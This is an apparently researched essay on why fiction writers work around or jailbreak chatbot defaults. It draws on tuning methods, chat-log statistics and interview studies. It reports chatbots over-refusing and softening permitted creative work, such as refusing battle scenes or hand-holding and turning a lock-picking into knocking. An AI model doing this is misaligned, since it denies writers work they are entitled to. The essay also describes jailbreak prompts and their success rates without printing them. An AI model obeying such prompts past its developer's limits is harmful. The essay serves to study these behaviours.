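# Jailbreaking chatbots for fiction: why users do it and what it shows about default behaviour

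## What a chatbot's default is and what it means to bypass it

A consumer chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that a company has tuned to answer people in conversation. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found some form of fiction in about a third of 573,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations, though 2% of the fiction users accounted for more than 80% of those conversations. Some writers find that the chatbot declines dark or sexual material, makes it gentler than they wanted, or writes every story in the same manner, and they look for ways around this. The more determined attempts are usually called "jailbreaking". What these workarounds show about a chatbot depends on where its habits come from and which of them a user can change just by asking.

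A novelist might ask a chatbot for a chapter narrated by an abusive father who beats his son, believes he is right to, and never repents. The chapter needs no sexual material or extreme gore. The chatbot may decline to write it, or it may write the chapter but have the father break down on the last page and beg forgiveness. It may also leave him unrepentant but write his narration in stock prose, with a clenched jaw and a ticking clock.

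### How a base model becomes a chatbot

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Given the first page of the father's chapter, it produces a plausible second page, and whether he repents depends on what tends to follow pages like that one. Given a request for a chapter, it may just as plausibly produce more requests, because the web also contains lists of writing prompts and the model has not yet been trained to treat the novelist's words as an instruction.

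*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of the next stage. It describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Then the model produced several replies to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. Such rankings are preference data, records of which of two or more replies a human or AI rater judged better. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any reply by how much the contractors would probably like it. In the last step, which involved no human ratings, the first model answered another 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers.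 The training procedure then adjusted the first model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects the taste of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. In a preliminary check, contractors who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result did not depend on a few individuals' quirks. But this does not show that novelists share the taste. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home, and a rater's idea of a good reply to that may be a poor guide to writing the abusive father.

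Developers have since changed the details. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a shift from human raters to AI judges, as well as methods that raise the probability of the preferred reply without a separate reward model. But a rater still compares replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely.

If raters compare two equally well-written versions of the father's chapter and most pick the one in which he is sorry, tuning will make remorse more likely. The effect may spread to other fathers in chapters that nobody rated. This can happen without anyone at the company writing a rule against unrepentant fathers, or even thinking about them.

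Prose style can drift in the same way. Raters may prefer familiar text over unusual text of equal quality, a tendency called typicality bias. If they do, tuning will push the model towards familiar images such as the ticking clock. This may lead to mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on a few likely answers. Song traces mode collapse to training that puts too much weight on a narrow set of preferred responses.

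### Four layers between the request and the story

The tuned weights are the first layer, and the novelist meets them together with three others.

The second is the system prompt, instructions that a company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, acknowledges that users may not know these messages exist. Outside companies that build products on OpenAI's models can add their own instructions, but they may not know what OpenAI has inserted. A homework app, for example, could tell the model to keep all stories suitable for families. The father would then soften in that app and stay harsh in another, even though both apps use the same model weights.

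An output filter is a classifier, separate from the chatbot's model, that blocks or removes text. Even if the model wrote the whole chapter as the novelist asked, the filter could block it and she would see an error message. OpenAI mentions related precautions outside the model, such as blocking specific requests and monitoring for unusual activity, but doesn't include them in the Spec's scope.

The fourth layer, the published rules, affects the story only through the training, prompts and filters that the company builds to match them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and gives several reasons why a model may depart from it. Training can lag behind a change in the rules, teach contrary behaviour by accident, or leave some situations uncovered, and what a model learns in one setting may carry over badly to another.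 The rules also differ by age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17, so an adult and a teenager who make the same request may properly get different chapters.

The novelist usually cannot tell which of these layers produced a response. "I can't help with that" might come from the weights, a hidden system prompt or a filter. The company needs to know which, because it can rewrite a system prompt without training anything, but it needs new training to remove behaviour that comes from the weights. Researchers have the same difficulty when they study a finished product. A softened story is evidence of how that product behaved that day, but they can treat it as evidence about tuning only after ruling out the other layers.

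### Defaults, and the ways they disappoint

A default is what a model writes when the user has not specified what they want. OpenAI describes its defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when no preference has been stated. Every chatbot must have defaults, since no request settles everything. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a user wrote the opening of a scene in which a character goes into labour two months early, and left the outcome open. GPT-3.5 had paramedics arrive and the character give birth to a healthy girl. Gupta and colleagues rightly call this a stereotypical happy ending, but the user had not asked for a different one. One story is also weak evidence of how often the model would end the scene that way.

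If the novelist had asked only for "a chapter narrated by an abusive father" and the model had made him repent, the repentance would also have been a default. If she disliked it, she could ask for him to stay as he is. A model's steerability is how far a plain, permitted request like this can move it away from its default. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, most of the spec consists of guidelines that users and developers can override. Some of these give way to context alone, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

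Models often follow such requests. One user in Gupta and colleagues' data asked GPT-4 for a scene in which two heroes of the video game *Persona 4* turn out to be sadistic and power-hungry, and GPT-4 wrote it, with a character "smiling wickedly". But readers can easily recognise such cartoonish villainy. A father who thinks he is a good parent, in a chapter that never corrects him, is a harder test because the model has to leave out any sign that somebody disapproves.

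A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that the developer's own rules allow, so the same reply may be an over-refusal at one company and correct at another. OpenAI tells its models to refuse only when its rules require it. Its October 2025 Spec restricts erotica and extreme gore but makes an exception for artistic contexts. The father's chapter contains neither, so refusing to write it would be an over-refusal by OpenAI's standard.

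Partial refusals are easy to misclassify. The same Spec includes a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. In the reply that OpenAI marks as compliant, the assistant says it cannot write explicit sex and offers a non-graphic story instead, so the user knows what is missing and why. This is a partial refusal but not an over-refusal, because that version of the Spec called for the omission.

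Softening means writing the requested story but making it milder, more hopeful or more moral than the user asked for. A clear example is the father who begs forgiveness after the novelist specified that he never would. Nothing in the reply marks the change, so a reader who had not seen her request would take it for an ordinary chapter with a redemptive ending, and someone counting refusals would record it as a success. OpenAI has a rule against something similar outside fiction. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the assistant should supply it, and OpenAI classes a reply that opens with ethical questions as a violation.

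Whether a reply shows softening or a default the user dislikes depends on what the user asked for. If the novelist ruled out remorse and the chatbot wrote it anyway, that is softening, and it also shows that steerability has failed on this point. If she didn't mention remorse, its appearance is part of the default. Anyone who tests a chatbot's stories therefore has to keep the prompts along with the replies.

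Stock prose is the hardest of the novelist's three disappointments to establish. A single chapter with a ticking clock may just be weak. Mode collapse shows only across many chapters, when different requests, or the same request repeated, keep producing the same few devices. Stock prose disappoints the novelist because she wanted something else, but not every user minds it. Gupta and colleagues describe a time-travel story from GPT-3.5 as melodramatic and clichéd, and add that this is more or less what the user had asked for.

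### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce output that its training or filters are meant to prevent. Most of what a dissatisfied writer does is too mild to count as one.

Usually she gives more direction. She explains that the father narrates in the present tense, that he is proud of his restraint, and that the chapter ends at dinner with nobody speaking. Long, specific requests are normal in this kind of writing. The median opening prompt in Gupta and colleagues' fiction data was 103 words, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a separate analysis of story requests to ChatGPT, found that these requests often combine instructions with a premise. A novelist who writes this way is using the chatbot as its maker intended. The same is true if she saves her preferences as custom instructions, which the chatbot applies to later conversations.

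A user may also switch to another model. Another company's chatbot may have different defaults, and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, runs without the first company's system prompt and filters. Switching bypasses the chatbot she was unhappy with but doesn't change how that chatbot behaves.

Jailbreaks should also be distinguished from pretext requests, which use a fictional frame to obtain something harmful outside the fiction. The standard example is a character who recites a working drug recipe. OpenAI forbids precise synthesis instructions in any context. The test is whether the dangerous part would still be useful without the story. The father's chapter contains nothing that would be. A pretext request counts as a jailbreak when the model's training is meant to stop it, but many people who try to jailbreak a chatbot for fiction want only the fiction.

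The word "meant" makes the definition hard to apply. Suppose the chatbot refuses to write a chapter that the company's rules allow, and the novelist finds a roundabout way to get it. Her method may look exactly like a jailbreak in a log, but she has worked around a mistake, because the training was never meant to prevent the chapter. She may not know this herself, since all she saw was the refusal.

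Users apply the word "jailbreak" more loosely. A commenter on the blog thezvi wrote of having to "soft-jailbreak" ChatGPT to get erotica that he believed the company's terms already permitted. He may have been wrong about the terms, but he used the word for overcoming the model's tendency to avoid such material and didn't think he was breaking a rule. Others use it for writing detailed prompts, saving preferences or switching to another service. One comment is not enough to tell how common this is, but a researcher who counts forum results for "jailbreak" should expect them to cover several different activities.

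Each way of getting around a default is evidence of something different. If a novelist gets the unrepentant father she wants by describing him more fully, the default did not suit her, but the model was steerable enough. If she has to save the instruction permanently, the mismatch keeps recurring. If she leaves for another service, the old one's logs will record only that she stopped writing. A true jailbreak points to an obstacle that the company put there on purpose, but does not settle whether the company was right to do so. Treating these cases as the same makes a chatbot with badly chosen defaults look like one with sound limits and some very persistent users.

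Repeated requests in a chat log don't necessarily mean that a user is struggling with the model. Some users in Gupta and colleagues' data submit nearly the same story request again and again. Gupta and colleagues allow that some of this is dissatisfaction, but argue that in many cases people simply enjoy reading another version. The "toxic" labels in the same data are also unreliable evidence of bypassing. Separate classifiers flag a conversation if any turn triggers them, so the user may have asked plainly for something grim and the chatbot may have written it.

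## Finding out what people ask chatbots to write

Anyone who sets a chatbot's defaults for fiction needs to know how many people ask for stories, and what kind. Companies could learn this from their logs, but outsiders rarely see them. The best public substitute is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The researchers put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing machine-learning models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the release of their chats before starting. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. Gupta and colleagues searched the 573,453 English ones for fiction.

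### Sorting half a million conversations

An initial search for the keywords "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" found 200,334 conversations, or 35% of the total. But "script" also matches requests for help with code, and the search misses requests for fiction that use none of these words, such as one asking what would have happened if Arya Stark from *Game of Thrones* had been a lady.

The researchers first used a word list to remove likely non-fiction, such as conversations that mention Python or a cover letter. They then showed o4-mini, an OpenAI model, the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation and asked whether the user wanted fiction, fanfiction or sexually explicit material. This method found 195,271 fiction conversations, or 34%. That is close to the keyword total, but the two sets overlap by only about half, so the similar totals don't confirm each other.

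In the better check, the three researchers read 300 random conversations, agreed on labels and compared them with o4-mini's. When o4-mini labelled a conversation as fiction, it was right 97% of the time, and it found 94% of the fiction that the researchers had found. For explicit material, the figures were 84% and 69%, so it missed nearly a third of the explicit conversations. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise the explicit share of all conversations from 10% to about 12%. This correction is rough, because at those rates only 30 or so of the 300 conversations would have been explicit.

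The "explicit" label covers requests that the chatbot declined, so it measures what people asked for. The label would also miss a romance that became explicit in the tenth exchange, because o4-mini was given only three.

The results also depend on how fiction is defined. Gupta and colleagues count anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts" as fiction. Zhao and colleagues classified 61.9% of a sample of WildChat's English conversations as "assisting/creative writing", but that category appears to include many kinds of writing help besides stories.

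### Counting conversations and counting users

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Ninety-eight of them ask one factual question each, and the other two ask for 50 stories each. Just over half of the requests are for fiction, but they come from only 2% of the users.

WildChat is a milder case. In it, 2% of fiction users account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimate about 10,000 users, apparently counting only those with fiction conversations, so 2% would be about 200 people. When they kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%.

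Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 34% measures how often a company's defaults for fiction take effect, so it is the figure to use for estimating how many stories a change would alter. The 7.1% describes a typical user better. If the choice of conversation is random, it is the chance that one conversation from one user will be a request for fiction. Neither figure measures the share of users who *ever* ask for a story. That share is probably above 7.1%, because someone with nine factual questions and one story has only a one-in-ten chance of appearing as a fiction user in the smaller sample.

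Of the fiction conversations, 49% are fanfiction, 27% are explicit and 35% carry WildChat's "toxic" label. These are also shares of conversations, so a few heavy users can shift them. The video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* accounts for 11.5% of the fiction, more than any other source, largely because one user began a story about its characters thousands of times. When only one conversation per user is counted, it drops far down the list, and *Game of Thrones* and *Pokémon* move up. Gupta and colleagues make this correction for fiction as a whole but not for explicit fiction, so the 27% does not show what share of fiction users want erotica.

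Counts of jailbreaks have this problem as well. Zhao and colleagues tracked the seven most common jailbreak prompts that users had copied from the internet. The one with the most uses has a name that advertises erotica, and 211 users sent it 3,903 times. The one with the most users was a general-purpose prompt that 531 people tried, though it worked only 16% of the time. (An attempt counted as a success if a classifier flagged the chatbot's reply.)

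The seven famous jailbreaks together appear fewer than 10,000 times in this log. Even if each use were in a different English conversation involving explicit fiction, about four-fifths of those conversations would contain none of the seven. Most requests for erotica in the log are therefore not copies of a famous jailbreak, though some of the people making them may have written their own jailbreaks.

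### What the stories are like

About nine in ten of the explicit conversations are also fiction, so at a company with similar users, rules on sexual text would apply mostly to stories.

The logs are much less informative about other dark material. The "toxic" label is a poor guide to violence and cruelty, because 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged were sexual. The previous section's chapter about the abusive father might never be flagged. Gupta and colleagues have no category for tragedy, cruelty or villains who go unpunished, so their figures don't measure how many people want what that novelist wants.

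They report that users often ask for familiar elements such as romance, time travel, vampires and happy endings. They give no count, but the observation complicates the idea that people who write fiction with chatbots mainly want dark stories and can't get them. Some are asking for the kind of ending that the novelist would call softened. Gupta and colleagues argue that judges of AI fiction should not penalise predictability in genres whose readers enjoy it. That seems right, but it is a poor defence of a chatbot that writes a happy ending for someone who has ruled one out.

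Familiar stories can still come from very detailed requests. Gupta and colleagues describe two kinds of heavy user. An "infinite story demander" asks for almost the same story again and again, sometimes for months. A "story cycler" does this for a while, then switches to another story and often returns to the first. One story cycler had more than 900 conversations over eleven months. A few dozen of them asked for a story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington, who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. One 182-word prompt named Meredith's school, had her buy a scarf at a market, and ended with "Add some dialogues." The user had fixed the plot but left the dialogue entirely to the model, so even someone who gives this much direction depends on the model's defaults for much of the prose.

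Gupta and colleagues also measured how much users repeat themselves. They grouped nearly identical opening prompts and compared the number of groups with the number of conversations. For example, someone with 100 fiction conversations and 15 distinct openings would have a repetition rate of 85%. The average rate is 85% among the ten most prolific users and 42% among all users with at least two fiction conversations. The *Doki Doki* user often restarted the same scene, then eventually copied part of a reply into a longer prompt and continued from there. This user seems to have discarded versions until one was good enough, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that only talking to users would settle the question.

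### Whose conversations these are

WildChat's users are anonymous and probably unusual among chatbot users. Gupta and colleagues suggest that they may be more technical or poorer than average, or live in countries that ban ChatGPT. They may also have come because a free chatbot without a login was a good place to try prohibited content, in which case the share of erotica would be higher in WildChat than among chatbot users in general.

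Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tested how unusual these users are by comparing a larger release of WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who were active on ten days or fewer, creative writing and editing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations but only 3.5% of Copilot conversations. The heaviest users don't explain this gap, because Hicke and Tomlinson removed every WildChat internet address with more than 161 conversations. That filter would probably have removed the Meredith Lexington user. Some heavy users may remain, since one person whose address keeps changing looks like several light users. Still, the comparison is a strong reason not to apply WildChat's 34% to other chatbots. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing chat logs, also describes the writing in WildChat as generally more creative than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large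 public collection.

The models are old as well. GPT-3.5 handled about three-quarters of the conversations in the original release, and its behaviour changed while the data was being collected. The share of chatbot replies that classifiers flagged as toxic fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI update. The replies are therefore poor evidence about a current chatbot's defaults. The requests may be a better guide to current use, because Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months and that shifts in overall use came mostly from new users. But people who expect a better response may ask for things that nobody tried with GPT-3.5.

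Researchers can also lose the relevant conversations when they clean the data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses WildChat to study how chatbots fail their users. Its sample of 100,000 conversations excludes those that ended in an immediate refusal and those tagged as explicit or adversarial. These exclusions make sense for a study of failures that are hard to see, but an estimate based on this sample of how often chatbots fail fiction writers would miss the most obvious refusals and most of the erotica.

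### What the companies report

OpenAI has far better data and reports far less fiction. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Games and role play made up 0.4% of the messages. Writing fiction made up 1.4%, according to the press article *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*. ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.4% would be roughly 37 million a day.

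Part of the difference from WildChat comes from the categories. A novelist who pastes in a chapter and asks for a harsher ending might be counted under editing, a separate and much larger category. If she asks for plot ideas, that may fall under "Practical Guidance", which includes creative ideation. The same research also has a second classification, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts its "Expressing" category at 11% of use. That category includes personal reflection as well as play, so it can't serve as a count of stories either.

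Chatterji and colleagues also excluded users who said they were under 18, logged-out users, banned accounts, deleted conversations, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Most of these exclusions protect privacy or have a technical reason. But people who write erotica may be more likely than average to delete their conversations or opt out, so the sample may understate how common erotica is. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it does. OpenAI has since published newer figures in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), which mainly covers growth by gender, age and country.

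Gupta and colleagues point out that recent usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotica. They suspect that the companies folded it into a broader category, and they take the omission as a sign that neither is being forthright. Anthropic's report may omit it for another reason. Chatterji and colleagues note that the company's 2025 study of Claude included only conversations that might involve an occupational task, which would exclude most stories that people write for fun. That explanation doesn't work for OpenAI, whose sample covers personal use. The absence of erotica from these reports is not evidence that demand for it is low.

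### Character.AI

The findings are different on a service built for role play. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied Character.AI, where users write characters for themselves and others to chat with. They analysed 1,468 of the most popular character descriptions and a random sample of 1,000 more.

In the popular group, 63% of the descriptions set up an intimate relationship with the user, compared with 51% in the random group. Unequal power featured in 26% of the popular descriptions and 16% of the random ones, and violence or abuse in 22% and 12%. The random sample shows what people create, while the popular one is closer to what people choose, so the audience seems to favour violent characters more than creators do. However, one of the two measures of popularity was the total number of messages, which a few devoted users can inflate.

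This is better evidence of an appetite for dark material than anything in WildChat, but much of it follows the conventions of romance. In one description, the character is abusive and doesn't love the user, who then wins him over. To write that story well, a chatbot has to portray his cruelty and also let him change. The novelist wants a father who is cruel throughout, so a company could satisfy most of the Character.AI audience without giving her what she wants.

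The descriptions show what creators intended, not what happened in the chats. They also don't represent only adults, because Character.AI still admitted teenagers when the researchers collected the data. The company announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18.

Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 Reddit posts, mostly from forums about the service. Some users complained that characters turned sexual without invitation, even in family stories. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common, but the company had recently tightened its filters, and people who are satisfied with a filter have little reason to post about it.

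## Finding out why users go around the defaults

A chat log may show that someone asked for the same scene six times without showing what was wrong with the first five versions. To find out, researchers have asked users and read what they write about chatbots elsewhere. The reasons they found differ enough that a company that treated them all as one complaint would fix the wrong thing. Frustrated users' responses vary much less. They reword the request, switch to another service, or run an open-weight model.

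### The studies with writers

The most detailed interviews with writers took place in 2022 and 2023 and concern models that companies have since replaced. The interviews are out of date as evidence about models, but the writers' reasons for going around the defaults may be less dated.

*Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes 13 published writers who were commissioned to use Wordcraft, a text editor that ran on Google's language model LaMDA. They had eight weeks to write a story of 1,000 to 1,500 words, kept journals and gave two interviews each. *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023) covers 17 students from American master's programmes in creative writing, who wrote 30 stories with GPT-3.5 and then filled in a survey. The researchers also kept the students' instructions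 to the model. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024) draws on workshops with 20 professional comedians, half of them at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and half online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then discussed the experience in focus groups.

These groups were small, and two of the three research teams chose people who already knew or used AI, so writers who refuse to use it are missing. The questions also invited complaint. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked for the system's main weaknesses. Mirowski and colleagues expected beforehand that comedians would object to censorship and bland language, and raised both subjects in the focus groups. Such studies can show that a motive exists and why people have it, but not how many users share it. The researchers also didn't set out to study jailbreaking. They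 recorded what writers wanted and missed. Those unmet wants give a writer a reason to go around a default, but they don't prove that anyone did.

A newer study, *Beyond Compliance* (2026), examined how writers who worry about relying on AI would react if a chatbot sometimes turned them down on purpose. It showed 22 creative writers refusals of harmless requests, in tones that ranged from humorous to critical. The study treats refusal as something that might help the writer, and doesn't explain why writers work around the refusals they dislike. Other research from 2026 draws on Reddit and mostly concerns people who use chatbots for romance or role play.

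### A blocked subject

The simplest reason users work around a chatbot's defaults is that it refuses to write about their subject. One writer in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, identified as NM, had a story in which two friends drink too much wine and sleep together. NM asked GPT-3.5 to describe the sex in more detail. The model declined, citing the need to keep its replies suitable for a general audience, and suggested leaving the draft as it was. Chatbots also refuse much tamer subjects. In an OpenAI forum thread, *ChatGPT Updates & Fantasy Writing Impact*, someone working on a medieval fantasy reported that ChatGPT would no longer help with battle scenes.

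A burst of such complaints followed a change that ChatGPT users noticed around 7 October 2025. Ledrake wrote on the same forum, in *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, that the chatbot now blocked or cleaned up sentences it had accepted before, such as a character's angry thought that he would kill someone. One person replied that ChatGPT had refused a romance in which two characters held hands. Another had written about a woman running her fingers along the edge of a sink while waiting for coffee, and ChatGPT said it couldn't continue with intimacy.

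If these accounts are accurate, both were over-refusals, because OpenAI's rules that month restricted erotica and extreme gore, and neither scene was close to either. But a forum post usually describes the refusal that prompted it and leaves out the earlier conversation. The woman at the sink appeared in a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own saved instructions, so those instructions or an earlier scene might have caused the refusal. Another user complained of over-refusal in a thread titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. The post's 111 likes show that other forum readers agreed, but not how often ChatGPT refuses permitted requests.

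Some evidence doesn't depend on which users complain. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested recent models on tasks from the design of interactive stories. OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four prompts as prohibited "cyber content", and kept refusing when the researchers tried again. The researchers considered all five prompts harmless. Five refusals are too few to give a rate, but they show that recent models still block harmless creative work, sometimes for reasons unrelated to sex or violence.

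Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* describes an older audit in which researchers collected more than 250,000 outputs from OpenAI's moderation classifier and found that it often flagged the scripts of real television shows for violence. The company decides whether a flag leads to a refusal, but a company that blocked every flagged text would block stories that have already aired on television.

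### An unwanted moral or happy ending

A writer can also get the story they asked for and dislike where it goes. One writer in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study said that all the endings GPT-3.5 offered came with a lesson. Another, SH, thought that it treated a satisfying ending as the same thing as a happy one. A third, KK, was mixing science fiction with horror, but in the model's version an alligator that had attacked a woman looked sad about it, and she realised that the alligators were not monsters. KK asked for alligators that were "not kind but unreadable and neutral". The model gave NM an outcome in which four friends overcome their differences and stage an art exhibition, and NM asked for something cynical.

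KK and NM stated these preferences only after reading the draft, so they were reacting to a default they disliked. But the survey suggests that more direction didn't always help. NM also complained about steerability, writing that the model stayed formulaic even when given an elaborate plot and specific questions, and described the work as "fighting against the AI".

The clearest account of softening comes from the October 2025 thread. A user's character was picking a lock. ChatGPT declined to give technical details, then continued the story with the character knocking on the door, because this was more respectful. A company could defend withholding the details, but the scene didn't need them, so ChatGPT could have left them out and still let the character pick the lock.

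In an undated forum post, *Is ChatGPT useful for me as a horror writer?*, a professional writer of psychological and erotic horror complained of unrequested endings in which everyone learns a lesson about friendship. The writer also noticed that ChatGPT would accept a scenario, then flag it as inappropriate once the character enjoyed it. The novelist with the abusive father could have the same problem, because her chapter is dark precisely because he approves of what he does.

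Michelle Taransky, a poet who took part in the Wordcraft study, found the tool "very reluctant to generate people doing mean things". Ippolito and colleagues link this to LaMDA's tuning for safe conversation, though one writer's impression can't establish the cause.

Some unwelcome turns make a story more violent. Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, another Wordcraft writer, wanted a fantasy town whose heroes are cartographers and builders, but the tool kept suggesting a warrior who fights off invaders. The model's tendency to repeat familiar stories explains this better than caution does. Wordcraft also suggested a character called Sarah in every participant's story, because the researchers had used that name in the hidden examples behind several of the tool's controls. The writers could not have known this and might reasonably have blamed the model.

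### The wish to do one's own moderating

Some of the comedians wanted to make the cuts themselves. One told Mirowski and colleagues that writing means going through weak or offensive versions and then fixing them, and that AI models start fixing before the writer has had a chance to explore. Another pointed out that a writer who dislikes the bad material won't use it. A third thought that if there have to be filters, the performers should set them.

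These comedians want to see even the drafts that don't belong on stage, so a filter that made no mistakes about what belongs there would still frustrate them. They disagree with the company about who should edit, and their wish is not in itself a sign of over-refusal or softening. To resolve the disagreement, the company would have to give users more control, not just make its refusals more accurate.

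The comedians' argument is strongest when only the writer sees the draft. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who try to make language models misbehave, and one of them also saw no harm in a rude reply that nobody else reads. But the same person described a case where the audience was not the person who had asked for the pictures. Somebody had manipulated a website that generated illustrated stories for children into showing decapitated people.

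Privacy doesn't settle every case either. A comedian who writes dark material told Mirowski and colleagues that the chatbot had stopped producing anything because it "thought I was going to commit suicide". This got in the way of a joke, but the same words from another user might have been a warning, and a company could reasonably accept spoiling some jokes to catch it.

### Material from a writer's own life or community

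The sharpest complaints in the focus groups came from comedians who wanted to write about people like themselves. One wanted the model's help with a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about "fostering a respectful and inclusive environment". Another described the model as uncomfortable with a monologue about an Asian woman, though it had written one from the perspective of a white man. A comedian whose show is about who decides what is politically correct found that the model removed the gay language. Someone else had to find other ways to say "white supremacy" and "terrorist".

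If the company's rules allow such comedy, declining the monologue was an over-refusal and removing the gay language was softening. The comparison with the white man is especially useful because it comes close to an experiment in which only the identity changes. It is weak evidence as an anecdote, since the two requests may have differed in other ways and the model might have answered differently on another day. But anyone with access to a chatbot can repeat the comparison with matched requests and enough attempts.

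A model can also steer a story away from this kind of material without refusing anything. When Nelly Geraldine Garcia-Rosas tried to write a lesbian romance in Wordcraft, the tool kept suggesting that she add a man or have the two women talk about friendship. Ippolito and colleagues suspect that such suggestions were most common where the training data had few similar stories. If so, lifting every restriction on the subject might not stop them. One of the comedians had a milder version of this problem, still getting characters called Maria, Evan and Lexi after switching the whole conversation to Indian languages.

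One user in the forum thread *Are there any authors using ChatGPT4 having difficulty with the violence/harm filters?* also ran into the filters while trying to write about their own life, which they said "may be a little rough". A company that wants to protect people from disturbing text may not have considered people who want to write about disturbing things that happened to them.

A joke about Asian women may be satire when an Asian comedian tells it and contempt when somebody else does. This is difficult for the company because its chatbot has only the text. Mirowski and colleagues accept that context separates offensive comedy from hate speech. They propose that communities agree on their own norms and tune models to match. This would work best for comedians whose communities agree about what is funny.

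### Erotic enjoyment

Many people who want sexual text want it for their own enjoyment, not to write for readers. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) collects accounts from users, several of whom value chatbots because they can get exactly the sexual content they want. One couldn't find it on pornography sites. Another grew frustrated with Character.AI's filter and looked for chatbots without one. For some, the habit had become compulsive.

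This motive doesn't show that a default is faulty. If a company's rules exclude erotica, these users want a product that the company doesn't offer. If the rules permit it, a refusal is an over-refusal whether or not the user is an author. For somebody who is trying to stop, a chatbot that refuses less may not be an improvement.

Forums are a poor guide to how common this motive is. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), less than 8% of the relationship posts in Reddit's AI-companion communities were mainly about sexual role play, while companionship and romance each had roughly six times as many. But the researchers gave each post a single topic, so a post about companionship that also described sex counted as companionship. People may also prefer not to discuss sex with strangers, and the amount of explicit fiction in WildChat suggests that private requests look different. Other samples overrepresent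 unhappy users. Kieserman and colleagues, for example, deliberately collected 830 posts about feeling addicted to Character.AI, so their data can't show how common that feeling is among the service's users.

The forums do show how people react when a service takes something away. When Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic role play, many users felt this as a real loss, and the company reversed its decision. In *Technically Love* (2026), Reddit users who disliked tighter limits often recommended other services to one another, mainly because those services were more flexible about erotic content and moderated less strictly. Several left a particular service but kept using AI for intimacy.

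### Play and curiosity about the limits

Inie and colleagues held their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each of them for further names. Most interviewees jailbroke models for fun, and curiosity about what the models could do was another strong motive. Some played a game with a fixed target, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead. Others wanted something entertaining to post, or hoped that a company would hire them. Many also worried about the harm these systems might do and wanted people to see that the safeguards fail.

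Someone playing this game is drawn to the limit itself. If OpenAI relaxed its rules on fiction, they would probably look for another rule to break, so this motive isn't a sign of over-refusal or softening.

Play and fiction overlap. One interviewee failed to get a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from Tolkien's novels, and Drax, from Marvel's films, then asked for a story in which the two sit in the woods and discuss their feelings, and found it hilarious. The chat log would show that the writer gave up on a violent scene and accepted a gentler one, but not how pleased the writer was with it.

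Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and defined the activity as non-malicious. Their sample was unlikely to include anyone who jailbreaks chatbots in private, for erotica or for something dangerous. The interviewees also vouched for their own good intentions, and the researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal.

### What happened to AI Dungeon

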